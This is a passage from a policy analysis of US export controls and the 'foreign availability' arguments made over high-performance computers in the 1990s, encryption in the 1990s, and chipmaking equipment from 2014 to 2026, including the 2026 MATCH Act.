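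No one had assessed the threat either. The study was required to examine how countries of concern could use these computers for military purposes, but it covered only American uses. Its principal author said the government did not collect the necessary data on other countries. The Defense Department insisted that it had taken the risks into account, but produced no new documents to show how. A former Defense official told GAO that the department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. The National Security Council refused to give GAO its material.

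Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered evidence on how other countries could use such computers in nuclear weapons work, but according to Commerce, it played no part in the decision. The department did not finish a formal study until June 1998. It concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear program most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range after their nuclear tests that May, because the tests had given them data to put into the machines. A new nuclear state would gain little, since personal computers were adequate for the simple designs it could build.

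GAO's second report tested the claim of foreign availability against the statutory description, and the claim clearly failed. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales and had to follow US rules. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third gave figures only by region. A German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to those of the United States. GAO reported that, among the countries of concern, China's machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but US officials could not confirm it. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS.

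American exporters told the auditors that they knew of no tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival. This is useful evidence because the companies had a strong incentive to report lost sales, but it does not show what would have happened under stricter controls. Since 1996 the companies had been able to sell most of their computers to civilian buyers in these countries without a license, so foreign rivals had little opportunity to take sales from them.

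### How the study's authors and Commerce replied

The Stanford authors told GAO that they had enough information for their conclusion, given its theoretical basis. But according to a GAO witness at the hearing, they admitted that they had not met the terms of their own definition when they called machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. Reinsch added that manufacturers had given the authors a good deal of confidential data on sales and competition, which they were not allowed to publish. Even if this is true, Congress could not check the most important evidence, much of which came from companies that wanted the controls relaxed.

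Reinsch told a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question". He conceded that, under the statutory test, foreign production was neither comparable in quality nor sufficient in quantity. But he thought the test no longer suited computers, although that March Commerce had told Congress that controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

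He argued first that factories around the world made chips by the million, and anyone who could combine enough of them could build a fast computer. He showed the senators a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS by itself. He said companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found dealers online in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. Some allied governments did not enforce American rules on re-export, so a computer sold freely to Europe could be resold to another country.

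Cochran had raised a problem with this argument earlier in the hearing, when he asked GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, whether, if American companies dominated the market, the computers were widely available abroad only because the United States chose not to control them. Johnson agreed that they could not otherwise be available without restriction. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly told GAO that American exports of computers and parts helped create foreign availability. Reinsch answered that stopping the leakage would mean restricting sales even to close allies, which he considered unrealistic.

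He also thought the statutory test required too much foreign supply, because a foreign industry that cannot compete with IBM can still defeat a control if China needs only "four or five, or maybe ten" computers for its weapons programs. He doubted that the computers mattered much, because engineers had designed the weapons in the current American arsenal on machines of less than 1,000 MTOPS. GAO replied that the Defense Department's own list of militarily critical technologies described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare and weapons of mass destruction. These positions are compatible, since a country may be able to build a weapon without a fast computer and still build a better one with it.

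Reinsch predicted that if Congress kept American companies out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European firms would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. He offered no estimate to support that timeline, and the forecast went untested because the thresholds kept rising.

### Licenses, illegal sales and the ten-day rule

The 1996 change quickly reduced licensing. Commerce approved 395 export licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. According to GAO, exports grew from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the minimum rating counted rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change.

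American companies exported 3,967 machines between January 1996 and September 1997. Of these, 72% went to friendly countries in tier 1 and only 220, or 5.5%, went to tier 3. China received 77 and India 19, all without individual licenses. The industry therefore had a small immediate stake in the most sensitive markets compared with Europe and Japan, though companies may have expected the sensitive markets to grow.

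IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia illegally sold 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 it pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. Reinsch called the sale an outright violation of clear rules. The case showed how much the system now depended on exporters' judgment about their customers. It was poor evidence that the computers could not be controlled, because the seller was the manufacturer's own subsidiary and not an unknown dealer in used machines.

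The defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The act also required Commerce to inspect every such computer after delivery, and the President to send Congress a report justifying any further increase in the thresholds.

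Reinsch said in September 1998 that the notice system was working. Agencies objected to about 15% of sales, and many of the companies then dropped the sale, for reasons he did not know. Exporters told GAO that they had lost no sales because of the rule. The inspections were less useful. They could confirm that a computer was still where it should be, but officials without special training could rarely tell what it was being used for. China had not allowed such visits before June 1998. Reinsch objected to inspecting every machine, including those the maker's technicians had just serviced, and wanted his staff to focus on doubtful cases. By then they had made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries and found a problem in one.

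### The increases of 1999 to 2001

In July 1999 the President raised the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. In January 2000 the threshold for military buyers and the level at which exporters had to give notice both rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The new thresholds for civilian and military buyers closely matched the expected ratings of computers with eight and four Intel chips, respectively, that were due on the market by July 2000, so the government was in effect basing its thresholds on Intel's product plans.

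Computer makers pressed for such increases through a lobbying alliance, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Slow reviews gave them a legitimate complaint. Goodman and colleagues had observed in 1995 that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up, which left old thresholds in force too long. They recommended a review at least every 12 months, using an open method and reliable data.

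The President's 1999 report to Congress did not meet that standard. GAO found good support for the report's statement that computers were becoming more powerful, but the report implied more foreign competition than the evidence showed. The government's own 1998 study had said that American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market. The report conceded that computers at the newly freed levels had serious military uses, including aircraft design and antisubmarine warfare, and said the government would have controlled them if they had not been so widely available. The act required an assessment of what those uses would mean for American security, but the report instead discussed the importance of a strong computer industry.

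The argument therefore depended on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which neither the regulations nor the report defined. GAO gave the example of eight-chip computers, which the report treated as uncontrollable although they had been on sale only since that summer, in much smaller numbers than machines with two or four chips. The report also suggested that owners could upgrade them without help, but three of the largest sellers told GAO that customers had to come back to the company to have each added chip modified. GAO asked Commerce to write specific criteria for both terms. Commerce answered that the terms required judgment and that it would explore the usefulness of defining them when Congress renewed the export law.

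The government continued to raise the tier 3 threshold without those definitions, to 28,000 MTOPS later in 2000 and then to 85,000 in an announcement in January 2001. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, 2006) still listed these computers among the technologies whose controls Congress might examine.

### Who was right

GAO was right that foreign availability was limited, and by the end of the 1998 hearing Commerce no longer disputed this. The countries of concern could not build comparable computers in quantity, and the foreign companies that could were subject to their own export controls.

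Whether the computers were uncontrollable depends on the performance level and the year. Commerce soon proved right about machines at 2,000 MTOPS. By October 1999, single chips from AMD and Motorola had ratings of 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS, so a threshold of 2,000 would have covered ordinary desktop computers. The United States also let companies sell chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China, who could combine them. The threshold Congress and GAO defended would have become unworkable within about two years, regardless of the quality of the analysis behind the decision to raise it.

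The forecast for 7,000 MTOPS is harder to defend. Reinsch told the senators that the market had borne it out, but GAO's export figures only partly support it. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 268 machines rated between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS and 329 rated above 7,000. The Stanford study had estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. The exports exceed the low end of that range but fall well short of the high end. The figures exclude sales inside the United States and smaller machines that owners later upgraded. However, when GAO asked federal agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers past the limits, the agencies had none.

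The administration was therefore probably right to raise the thresholds but did not show that it had chosen the right levels. The military threshold, for example, seems to have been only loosely based on the evidence. According to the study, nobody could control machines below 4,000 MTOPS, yet officials set the threshold at 2,000 and could not document why. They told GAO they had wanted to be conservative. Johnson took the lower number as a sign that industry had not dictated the result, since companies would have wanted a higher one.

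The Energy Department gave good reasons to think that the computers could help China's weapons designers, but neither side measured how much they did, so the harm to security is still uncertain. Reinsch's best argument about weapons laboratories was that they needed only a handful of machines, because a smuggler can probably get ten machines past export controls. The same argument is much weaker for a buyer who needs tens of thousands of chips to train AI models, since controls can still block most of those chips even if some are smuggled through.

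## Encryption, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the US government loosened its controls on fast computers but still refused most licenses to export strong encryption. Software companies replied that foreign firms were already selling it, and compiled lists of hundreds of foreign products as proof.

### Encryption as a munition

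For most of the twentieth century, governments were the main users of encryption, and they tried to read each other's messages. The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List alongside weapons. It took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption abroad and to give officials an early look at commercial products, because companies had to show the government any product they wanted to export.

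Encryption's place on the Munitions List also made foreign availability arguments much less useful to exporters. The law required officials to consider foreign availability for dual-use goods on the Commerce Department's list, but the State Department could ignore it for munitions. The department had no deadline for a decision, and companies could not challenge a refusal in court.

Most of the argument was about key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys that an attacker with no better method has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key, in 1977, and it became the usual choice worldwide. Companies could generally export DES only for financial uses or to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

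In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, won quick export approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. The following January, a student at MIT did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine would have taken roughly 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

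A program that uses long keys can still be insecure if it chooses or stores them badly, so it was hard to judge foreign products from their labels.

### Counting foreign products

The Software Publishers Association commissioned the first large list of foreign encryption products in May 1993. That October, Walker (1993) told a House subcommittee that the researchers had found 264 products from 21 countries, 123 of which used DES. The researchers gathered brochures, trade articles and replies to requests on the internet. At least two people read each brochure, and the team telephoned vendors when the technical details were unclear.

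Trusted Information Systems, a security company that could not export its own DES-based email program, ordered encryption programs from six suppliers in Britain, Israel, Denmark, Germany and Russia. All arrived within days, and Stephen Walker, the company's president, judged the DES programs first-rate. The deliveries were good evidence that the products existed and that the sellers would ship them to the United States, but not that they would ship them to the countries that most concerned the NSA.

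Officials from Commerce and the NSA met the researchers in July 1993 and, by Walker's account, seemed satisfied with their method. Later that month a government representative said a list of products was not enough and the government needed to know their effect on the market. Walker took this as an excuse for delay and said Commerce normally required only proof that foreign products existed. He was right that market share is not part of the legal test, but the test does require comparable quality and sufficient quantity.

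Walker also described how his company was getting around the controls. It could not sell its email program even to the British Ministry of Defence, so its British office hired local scientists to write a new version from the same public specifications. An American company was thus creating the foreign product itself, in response to the controls.

Trusted Information Systems maintained the list until December 1997, when it had 656 foreign products from 29 countries. An earlier version listed at least 800 products, foreign and American. The National Research Council found that the company had brochures for all of these but copies of fewer than 10%. The council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws in the products. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The committee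 assumed that testing would reveal more flaws, since companies do not advertise them. However, it had no reason to think that American security programs were better on average, so the flaws were not a reason to doubt that the foreign products were comparable to American ones.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues published the best-known list on June 10, 1999, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They updated the earlier survey at George Washington University with the help of a security company's research laboratory. They posted requests to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade publications and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES.

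Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the work. A New York Times article identified the group as a computer industry lobby and pointed out that the survey had no evidence of how much people abroad actually used encryption. The article appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), the record of a hearing held the day the survey appeared. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average. They based this on foreign products that the laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but described no tests and did not say how many products they had examined.

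The survey's profiles of nine foreign companies were more informative than its total. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Hoffman and colleagues quoted a government advisory committee as saying that Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were also losing sales of other banking software because of the controls. Check Point, an Israeli company, is weaker evidence of such losses. It led the world market for firewalls, but it made 45% of its sales in the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

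### What the government and the National Research Council found

Industry complaints led the White House to order a study of the encryption market in late 1994. Commerce and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. Reinsch (1996) described the study's methods to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commerce gathered information through 31 embassies, polled security specialists at ten large companies and sent a questionnaire to about 200 software firms. Only 36 firms replied, and Reinsch concluded that many were unwilling or unable to quantify the harm from export controls.

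The NSA bought and studied 28 foreign encryption programs, far fewer than the industry lists included, but it examined them much more closely. It found that some were less secure than advertised, according to a Commerce press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. The NSA wanted to keep the export controls, so it was not a neutral judge.

The study found that nearly all general-purpose software with encryption, such as word processors and databases, was American and had few viable foreign competitors. In specialized security software, however, American companies faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. The study also found that a foreign product labeled "DES" could take sales from American companies even if it was weaker than claimed, because customers had no way to check. An exporter can therefore lose sales to a foreign product that would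 fail the legal test of comparable quality.

In 1996 the National Research Council similarly concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American companies dominated everyday software and very few foreign vendors built encryption into theirs. Separate encryption programs were less convenient, so people used them less. But the council noted that major powers already had their own practically unbreakable encryption, which the controls could not affect. It also noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, where there were no restrictions, so lack of interest probably explained part of the low use abroad.

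The council was also skeptical of the industry's figures for lost sales. Estimates of the affected market ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, depending on whether they counted only security products or everything that might include encryption. The council could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100. It recommended allowing exports of DES and relaxing the other controls gradually.

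The industry lists were good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption. But the NSA also collected intelligence from people who took no special precautions, and the lists could not show what would happen if ordinary software began encrypting those people's messages automatically.

### Executive Order 13026

In November 1996 President Clinton prepared to move commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, where the foreign availability rules for dual-use goods would normally have applied. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), exempted encryption from those rules. The order states that exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. It adds that officials could not disclose the facts about foreign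 availability, or let a court review them, without revealing or implicating classified information.

The order therefore exempted encryption from the mandatory foreign availability provisions of the Export Administration Act and the regulations based on them, including the Part 768 procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign availability but never had to approve a license or lift a control because of it. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports.

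The NSA had a good argument that exports could do harm despite foreign competition. Suppose a drug trafficker could buy a German encryption program but never bothers to. If the American email program he already uses starts encrypting everything, the NSA can no longer read his messages. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told the June 1999 hearing that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that the agency's work depended on this. The National Research Council's findings about convenience support this argument.

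The secrecy argument was also reasonable up to a point. To show that a foreign product was not comparable in quality, the NSA might have had to explain how it could break the product's encryption. Customers would then have switched products, or the vendor would have fixed the flaw. McNamara testified that foreign products were often less secure than advertised, but she did not name any. She may have withheld the names to protect the NSA's methods, or the agency may have had little evidence.

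The main problem with the order was that companies could not check or rebut the government's evidence, and the agency with the most technical knowledge also had a strong interest in the outcome. The order also let the President keep the controls indefinitely, whereas a national security override would have kept them for at most 18 months unless the foreign supply ended.

The order also went further than secrecy required. Commerce and the NSA had published general findings about foreign products ten months earlier, and information about prices, distributors and sales is mostly commercial. The President could have kept the codebreaking evidence secret and left the rest of the test in place. The order also covered both encryption built into everyday software, where the case for an exemption was strongest, and specialized security products, where the government's study had found foreign competition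 and the case was much weaker.

### How the government relaxed the controls

The Clinton administration at first used export licenses to promote key recovery, a system in which a third party, or sometimes the company using the encryption, holds a spare key that police can obtain with a court's authority. Companies that agreed to develop it could export stronger products. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the administration then gave up that condition and most of the others:

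| Date | What companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Any key length with key recovery, and 56-bit products without it | For 56-bit products, a promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| May 1997 | Any key length for financial transactions | A one-time review |
| 1998 | 56-bit products to nearly all countries, and longer keys to US subsidiaries, banks, insurers, health organizations and online merchants | A one-time review, with limits on country or use for some buyers |
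| September 1999 (announced) | Any key length to non-government buyers, and retail products to any buyer, in all but seven countries | A technical review, and reports on many exports of products above 64 bits |
| January 2000 (in force) | As announced, with a broader definition of "retail" and easier export of source code | As announced, with some changes |

The seven excluded countries were those the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Some controls remained after 2000. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* describes a policy of reviewing products before sale, collecting reports on exports and requiring licenses for some sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries.

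### Foreign availability and the other causes

The pattern of these changes suggests that foreign availability was not their main cause. If it had been, the limits would probably have followed what foreign companies sold. By 1993, programs using the Swiss algorithm IDEA, which has a 128-bit key, were already available from internet sites around the world. Yet until 1999 the rules depended mostly on who the buyer was and whether the product had key recovery.

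Foreign availability probably helped defeat key recovery, the policy that the export rules were supporting. In September 1997 Litt (1997), speaking for the Justice Department, told Congress that much of the world was moving toward a consensus on key recovery and advised against lifting the export controls for "uncertain commercial benefits". A year later the administration stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery. According to the advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quoted, foreign governments and vendors often told customers that all American encryption came with a back door for the US government. Those customers could choose foreign products instead.

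Because of online commerce, the government relaxed the rules first for banks, then for insurers, health organizations and online merchants, all of which needed to protect customers' data. Reinsch told the 1999 hearing that electronic commerce needed strong encryption to keep growing. The administration could therefore justify these exceptions without conceding anything about foreign competitors.

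Pressure from Congress was also growing. By June 1999 the SAFE Act, a House bill to free most encryption exports, had 257 cosponsors, well over half the House. A Senate bill, the PROTECT Act, would have brought back foreign availability as a binding test. A board with a private-sector majority would have decided whether comparable products were available or would be within 12 months. The board's findings would have needed the Commerce Secretary's approval, but companies could have challenged the Secretary's decision in court.

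Officials from Commerce, Justice and the NSA opposed the board. McNamara said it would hand control of export policy to the private sector. James Robinson of the Justice Department objected that a foreign product with the same key length would count even if it was hard to use, had few users or served a different purpose. His objections were also reasonable criticisms of the industry lists. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but neither bill became law. The administration's decision that September gave exporters much of what the bills would have given them, without a binding test.

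Senator John Kerry is the clearest example of a politician who said foreign availability had changed his mind. He had hoped the government could shape the market abroad, but he told the hearing that the growth of foreign products made this hard to believe, and he cited the new count of 805 products. However, as an original cosponsor of the PROTECT Act, he had backed the bill before the survey came out, so the new figures seem to have confirmed an opinion he already held.

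Several challengers argued in court that requiring a license to publish source code, the human-readable form of a program, violated the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption software, though other courts had ruled for the government. These cases help explain why the January 2000 rules treated source code more generously, but they were less relevant to finished commercial products.

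Privacy groups visibly influenced the details of the rules. They joined companies and internet advocates in criticizing the draft in late 1999, and Commerce then broadened it. The administration also sought other ways to read encrypted data. Alongside the September announcement, it proposed a law on access to stored keys and funding for an FBI technical center.

Events abroad also suggest that foreign supply was not the deciding factor. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which closed a gap in their earlier rules. Each government still applied its own policy, and many allowed such exports. But the agreement gave Washington a better chance than before of limiting foreign supply, yet nine months later Washington dropped most of its own restrictions.

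The failure of key recovery and the needs of online commerce therefore explain the timing and form of the changes better than foreign availability does. Foreign availability mattered mainly as an argument that the controls were futile, which made them harder to defend in Congress.

### The survey of 2016

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count when governments were considering laws that would force companies to put back doors in encryption. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most of any foreign country, with 112. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, meaning anyone could read and reuse the code.

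The researchers asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched app stores, code repositories and other websites. They called their total a lower bound. The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't show that foreign supply shrank, since neither survey was complete. Very few products appeared in both surveys.

The claim that strong encryption was available abroad held up well. The best evidence for the quality of foreign encryption was that designers outside the United States created both the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government chose in 2000 to replace DES, and a later standard, SHA-3. Evidence about individual products was thin because Schneier and colleagues judged them from marketing materials.

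Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey showed export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The 2016 survey cannot settle the question either, since American companies had by then been exporting strong encryption fairly freely for 16 years. The 2016 survey also found that the United States still made the most encryption products and the most widely used ones. This fits the government's view in the 1990s that freeing American exports would affect far more users than the number of foreign products suggested.

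### Why the claim was stronger for software than for chips

Encryption software easily meets the requirement of sufficient quantity. Anyone with one good copy can make a million more at almost no cost, and each works as well as the original, so nobody needed to estimate how much a foreign supplier could produce. The National Research Council noted that a floppy disk containing an encryption program looked like any other disk, and that people could send the program over a telephone line. Someone can also carry an encryption algorithm across a border in their head.

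Software development can also continue after the original developers stop. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, groups in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it as three separate projects. Companies can move just as easily. Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland that year.

Unlike copies of encryption software, every AI chip has to be made in a factory. A published chip design does not give a country the equipment, materials and skilled workers to manufacture it, and a chipmaker cannot move a factory to another country by copying files. Quantity also matters much more for chips, because training a large model takes many of them, while one copy of an encryption program can protect all of a buyer's messages. A list of foreign chips without production figures is therefore very weak evidence of foreign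 availability.

For export control, encryption devices are closer to chips than encryption software is. The National Research Council thought governments could control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as traditional munitions, and in 1993 much of the foreign encryption market was still hardware. The industry lists counted each product once, whether it was a device from a small workshop or a program that anyone could download.

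## Chipmaking equipment and allied suppliers, 2014 to 2026

Chip factories depend on machines that only a few companies can make. Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating to mark out part of the circuit. An etching tool then cuts away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other tools deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle many times.

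Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make etching and deposition tools. Lithography has fewer suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and of the most advanced immersion machines, according to The Next Web. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines than the same light could through air.

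In 2014 American toolmakers cited a competitor in China. Since 2022 the dispute has mostly been about suppliers in the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments can impose their own controls.

### The plasma etching assessment

Plasma etching tools cut with an electrically charged gas instead of a liquid. In 2014 the United States required a license to send China the more precise "anisotropic" kind, which cuts mostly straight down so that narrow features keep their shape. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the control covered tools that were designed or optimized for features of 65 nanometers or less and whose results varied by no more than 10% across a wafer, excluding the outer 2 millimeters. Factories use such tools to make flash memory, microprocessors, and parts for radars and satellite communications.

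SEMI, the equipment makers' association, filed its claim on July 16, 2014, after what Silicon Semiconductor described as years of discussion and negotiation. SEMI identified a manufacturer in China and gave BIS its own detailed analysis. BIS judged this sufficient to open an assessment on September 8 and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese companies and models, production and sales figures, and any test results. It also asked what the control was costing American companies, although that cost is not one of the four criteria.

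BIS officials then went to China and visited a producer whose tool met the specifications in the control, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) that was using a Chinese-made tool. GAO had found in 1988 that foreign manufacturers and their customers were unlikely to share evidence with the US government, but both companies let the officials in. Decontrol would benefit the foundry by giving it more suppliers to choose from.

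The Under Secretary for Industry and Security found that the Chinese tools met all four criteria. The Federal Register (2015) published the determination on February 9, five months after the assessment opened. This was about the limit that Part 768 sets and faster than most cases in the 1980s.

The control also implemented an entry on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on changes by consensus at a meeting each December. BIS asked the State Department to propose deleting the entry but did not wait for the other 40 governments to agree. In May 2015, ten months after SEMI filed its claim, BIS made the tools, and the software and technology for them, eligible for an exception that let companies ship to civilian buyers in China without an individual license (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, 2015).

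### Testing the etching finding

BIS had better evidence that the tools were available in fact than in any earlier case. It saw the product at the factory that made it and at one that used it, so it did not have to rely on brochures.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. BIS confirmed that the Chinese tool met the control's specifications, and a working foundry is a reasonable sign that a tool is reliable enough to use. But the control had no upper limit on performance, so it also covered American tools that could make features far smaller than 65 nanometers, and BIS relaxed it for all of them. In its published determination, BIS did not state how far below 65 nanometers the Chinese tool could go. In 1989 Commerce avoided this problem by lifting controls on mid-range desktop computers but keeping them on faster ones.

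BIS published no production figures, so outsiders cannot check its finding on quantity. It may well have had such figures, since it had asked for them and offered to keep them confidential.

The tools came from a Chinese company and so seem to count as non-US, but BIS published nothing about American parts inside them. The issue was still open in 2026, when members of Congress proposed that Chinese toolmakers should no longer benefit from American or allied components.

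BIS was probably right about tools at the 65-nanometer level, though it is harder to judge whether it was right about the best tools it decontrolled. By 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rated Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level that advanced chip production requires, but that was 11 years after the United States relaxed its control. The case is also relevant to the argument that controls create foreign rivals. Chinese etching tools kept improving after the change, so easier access to American tools did not stop a Chinese industry from growing, although it may have slowed it.

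### The controls of October 2022 and the allied suppliers

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed much broader controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a revision that followed public comments, BIS said the controls aimed to restrict China's military modernization and its ability to violate human rights, and that they interfered with trade "no more than necessary".

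American toolmakers complained that they would lose orders to Dutch and Japanese companies that were free to fill them. The foreign availability argument was plausible for etching and deposition tools, since Tokyo Electron sold comparable machines in volume. American companies had no sales of advanced lithography machines to lose, because China could buy these only from ASML. A control that did not bind ASML would therefore not have kept the machines out of China.

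The allies then tightened their own rules in 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment but exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, leaving those governments to control it themselves.

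The most important remaining difference was servicing. According to ChinaTalk, the American companies KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. Toolmakers keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and ChinaTalk estimates that this work in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income.

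### Did the rivals gain?

The available sales figures do not show a clear shift from American to allied companies. The Next Web reported these figures for three of the largest toolmakers:

| Company | Sales to China | What the company expected next |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | 33% of revenue in 2025 | About 20% in 2026 |
| Lam Research (US) | 43% of revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, or $2.28 billion | Below 30% in 2026 |
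| Applied Materials (US) | Not given | A loss of $600 million to $710 million in China revenue in fiscal 2026 |

Three years after the controls began, Lam depended more on China than ASML did, even though it faced stricter rules. American toolmakers could clearly still sell in China. But Lam might have sold more without the controls, and Applied Materials expected a substantial loss.

ASML's sales in China are also poor evidence of a gain at American expense, because Lam and Applied Materials do not make lithography machines and so did not lose those sales. Tokyo Electron is the company that could have taken their orders. To support the complaint, American companies would have to show that Tokyo Electron's share of Chinese purchases rose at their expense after October 2022. An increase in its total sales would not be enough, because Chinese factories had a reason to buy early from every supplier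 before the rules tightened again.

The complaint is much stronger for servicing. There the rules themselves kept American companies out of work that allied companies could still do.

### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The sponsors argued in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that China could get from allied companies the tools and servicing that American companies were not allowed to provide.

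The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, set out this timetable:

| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| At once | The Commerce and State Departments begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 days | They send Congress a list of the tools and Chinese factories to control |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks |
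| 150 days | They certify that allies have matched the controls, or extend US controls to the countries that have not |
| Up to 240 days | The latest deadline, if allies are taking concrete steps and the departments use a one-time extension |

The United States could lift its controls on an ally's tools once the ally adopted matching controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own. The bill would expire after five years and would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

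The bill also contained its own foreign availability test. It covered tools that no "country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia) made in high volume with capabilities comparable to those of the world's leading product. A comparable tool from the Netherlands or Japan would therefore not count against a control.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defined "comparable" more precisely than Part 768 does. A Chinese tool would count as comparable only if advanced chipmakers based outside the countries of concern would be at least as willing to use it in mass production as the market leader's tool, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. This is a good test because chipmakers have a strong incentive to choose the right equipment for their own factories. It is also much stricter than the 2015 assessment, in which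 the foundry BIS visited was in China and could not freely buy every foreign tool. But officials would have to predict what chipmakers would choose, and chipmakers might avoid a Chinese tool for political reasons even if it worked well.

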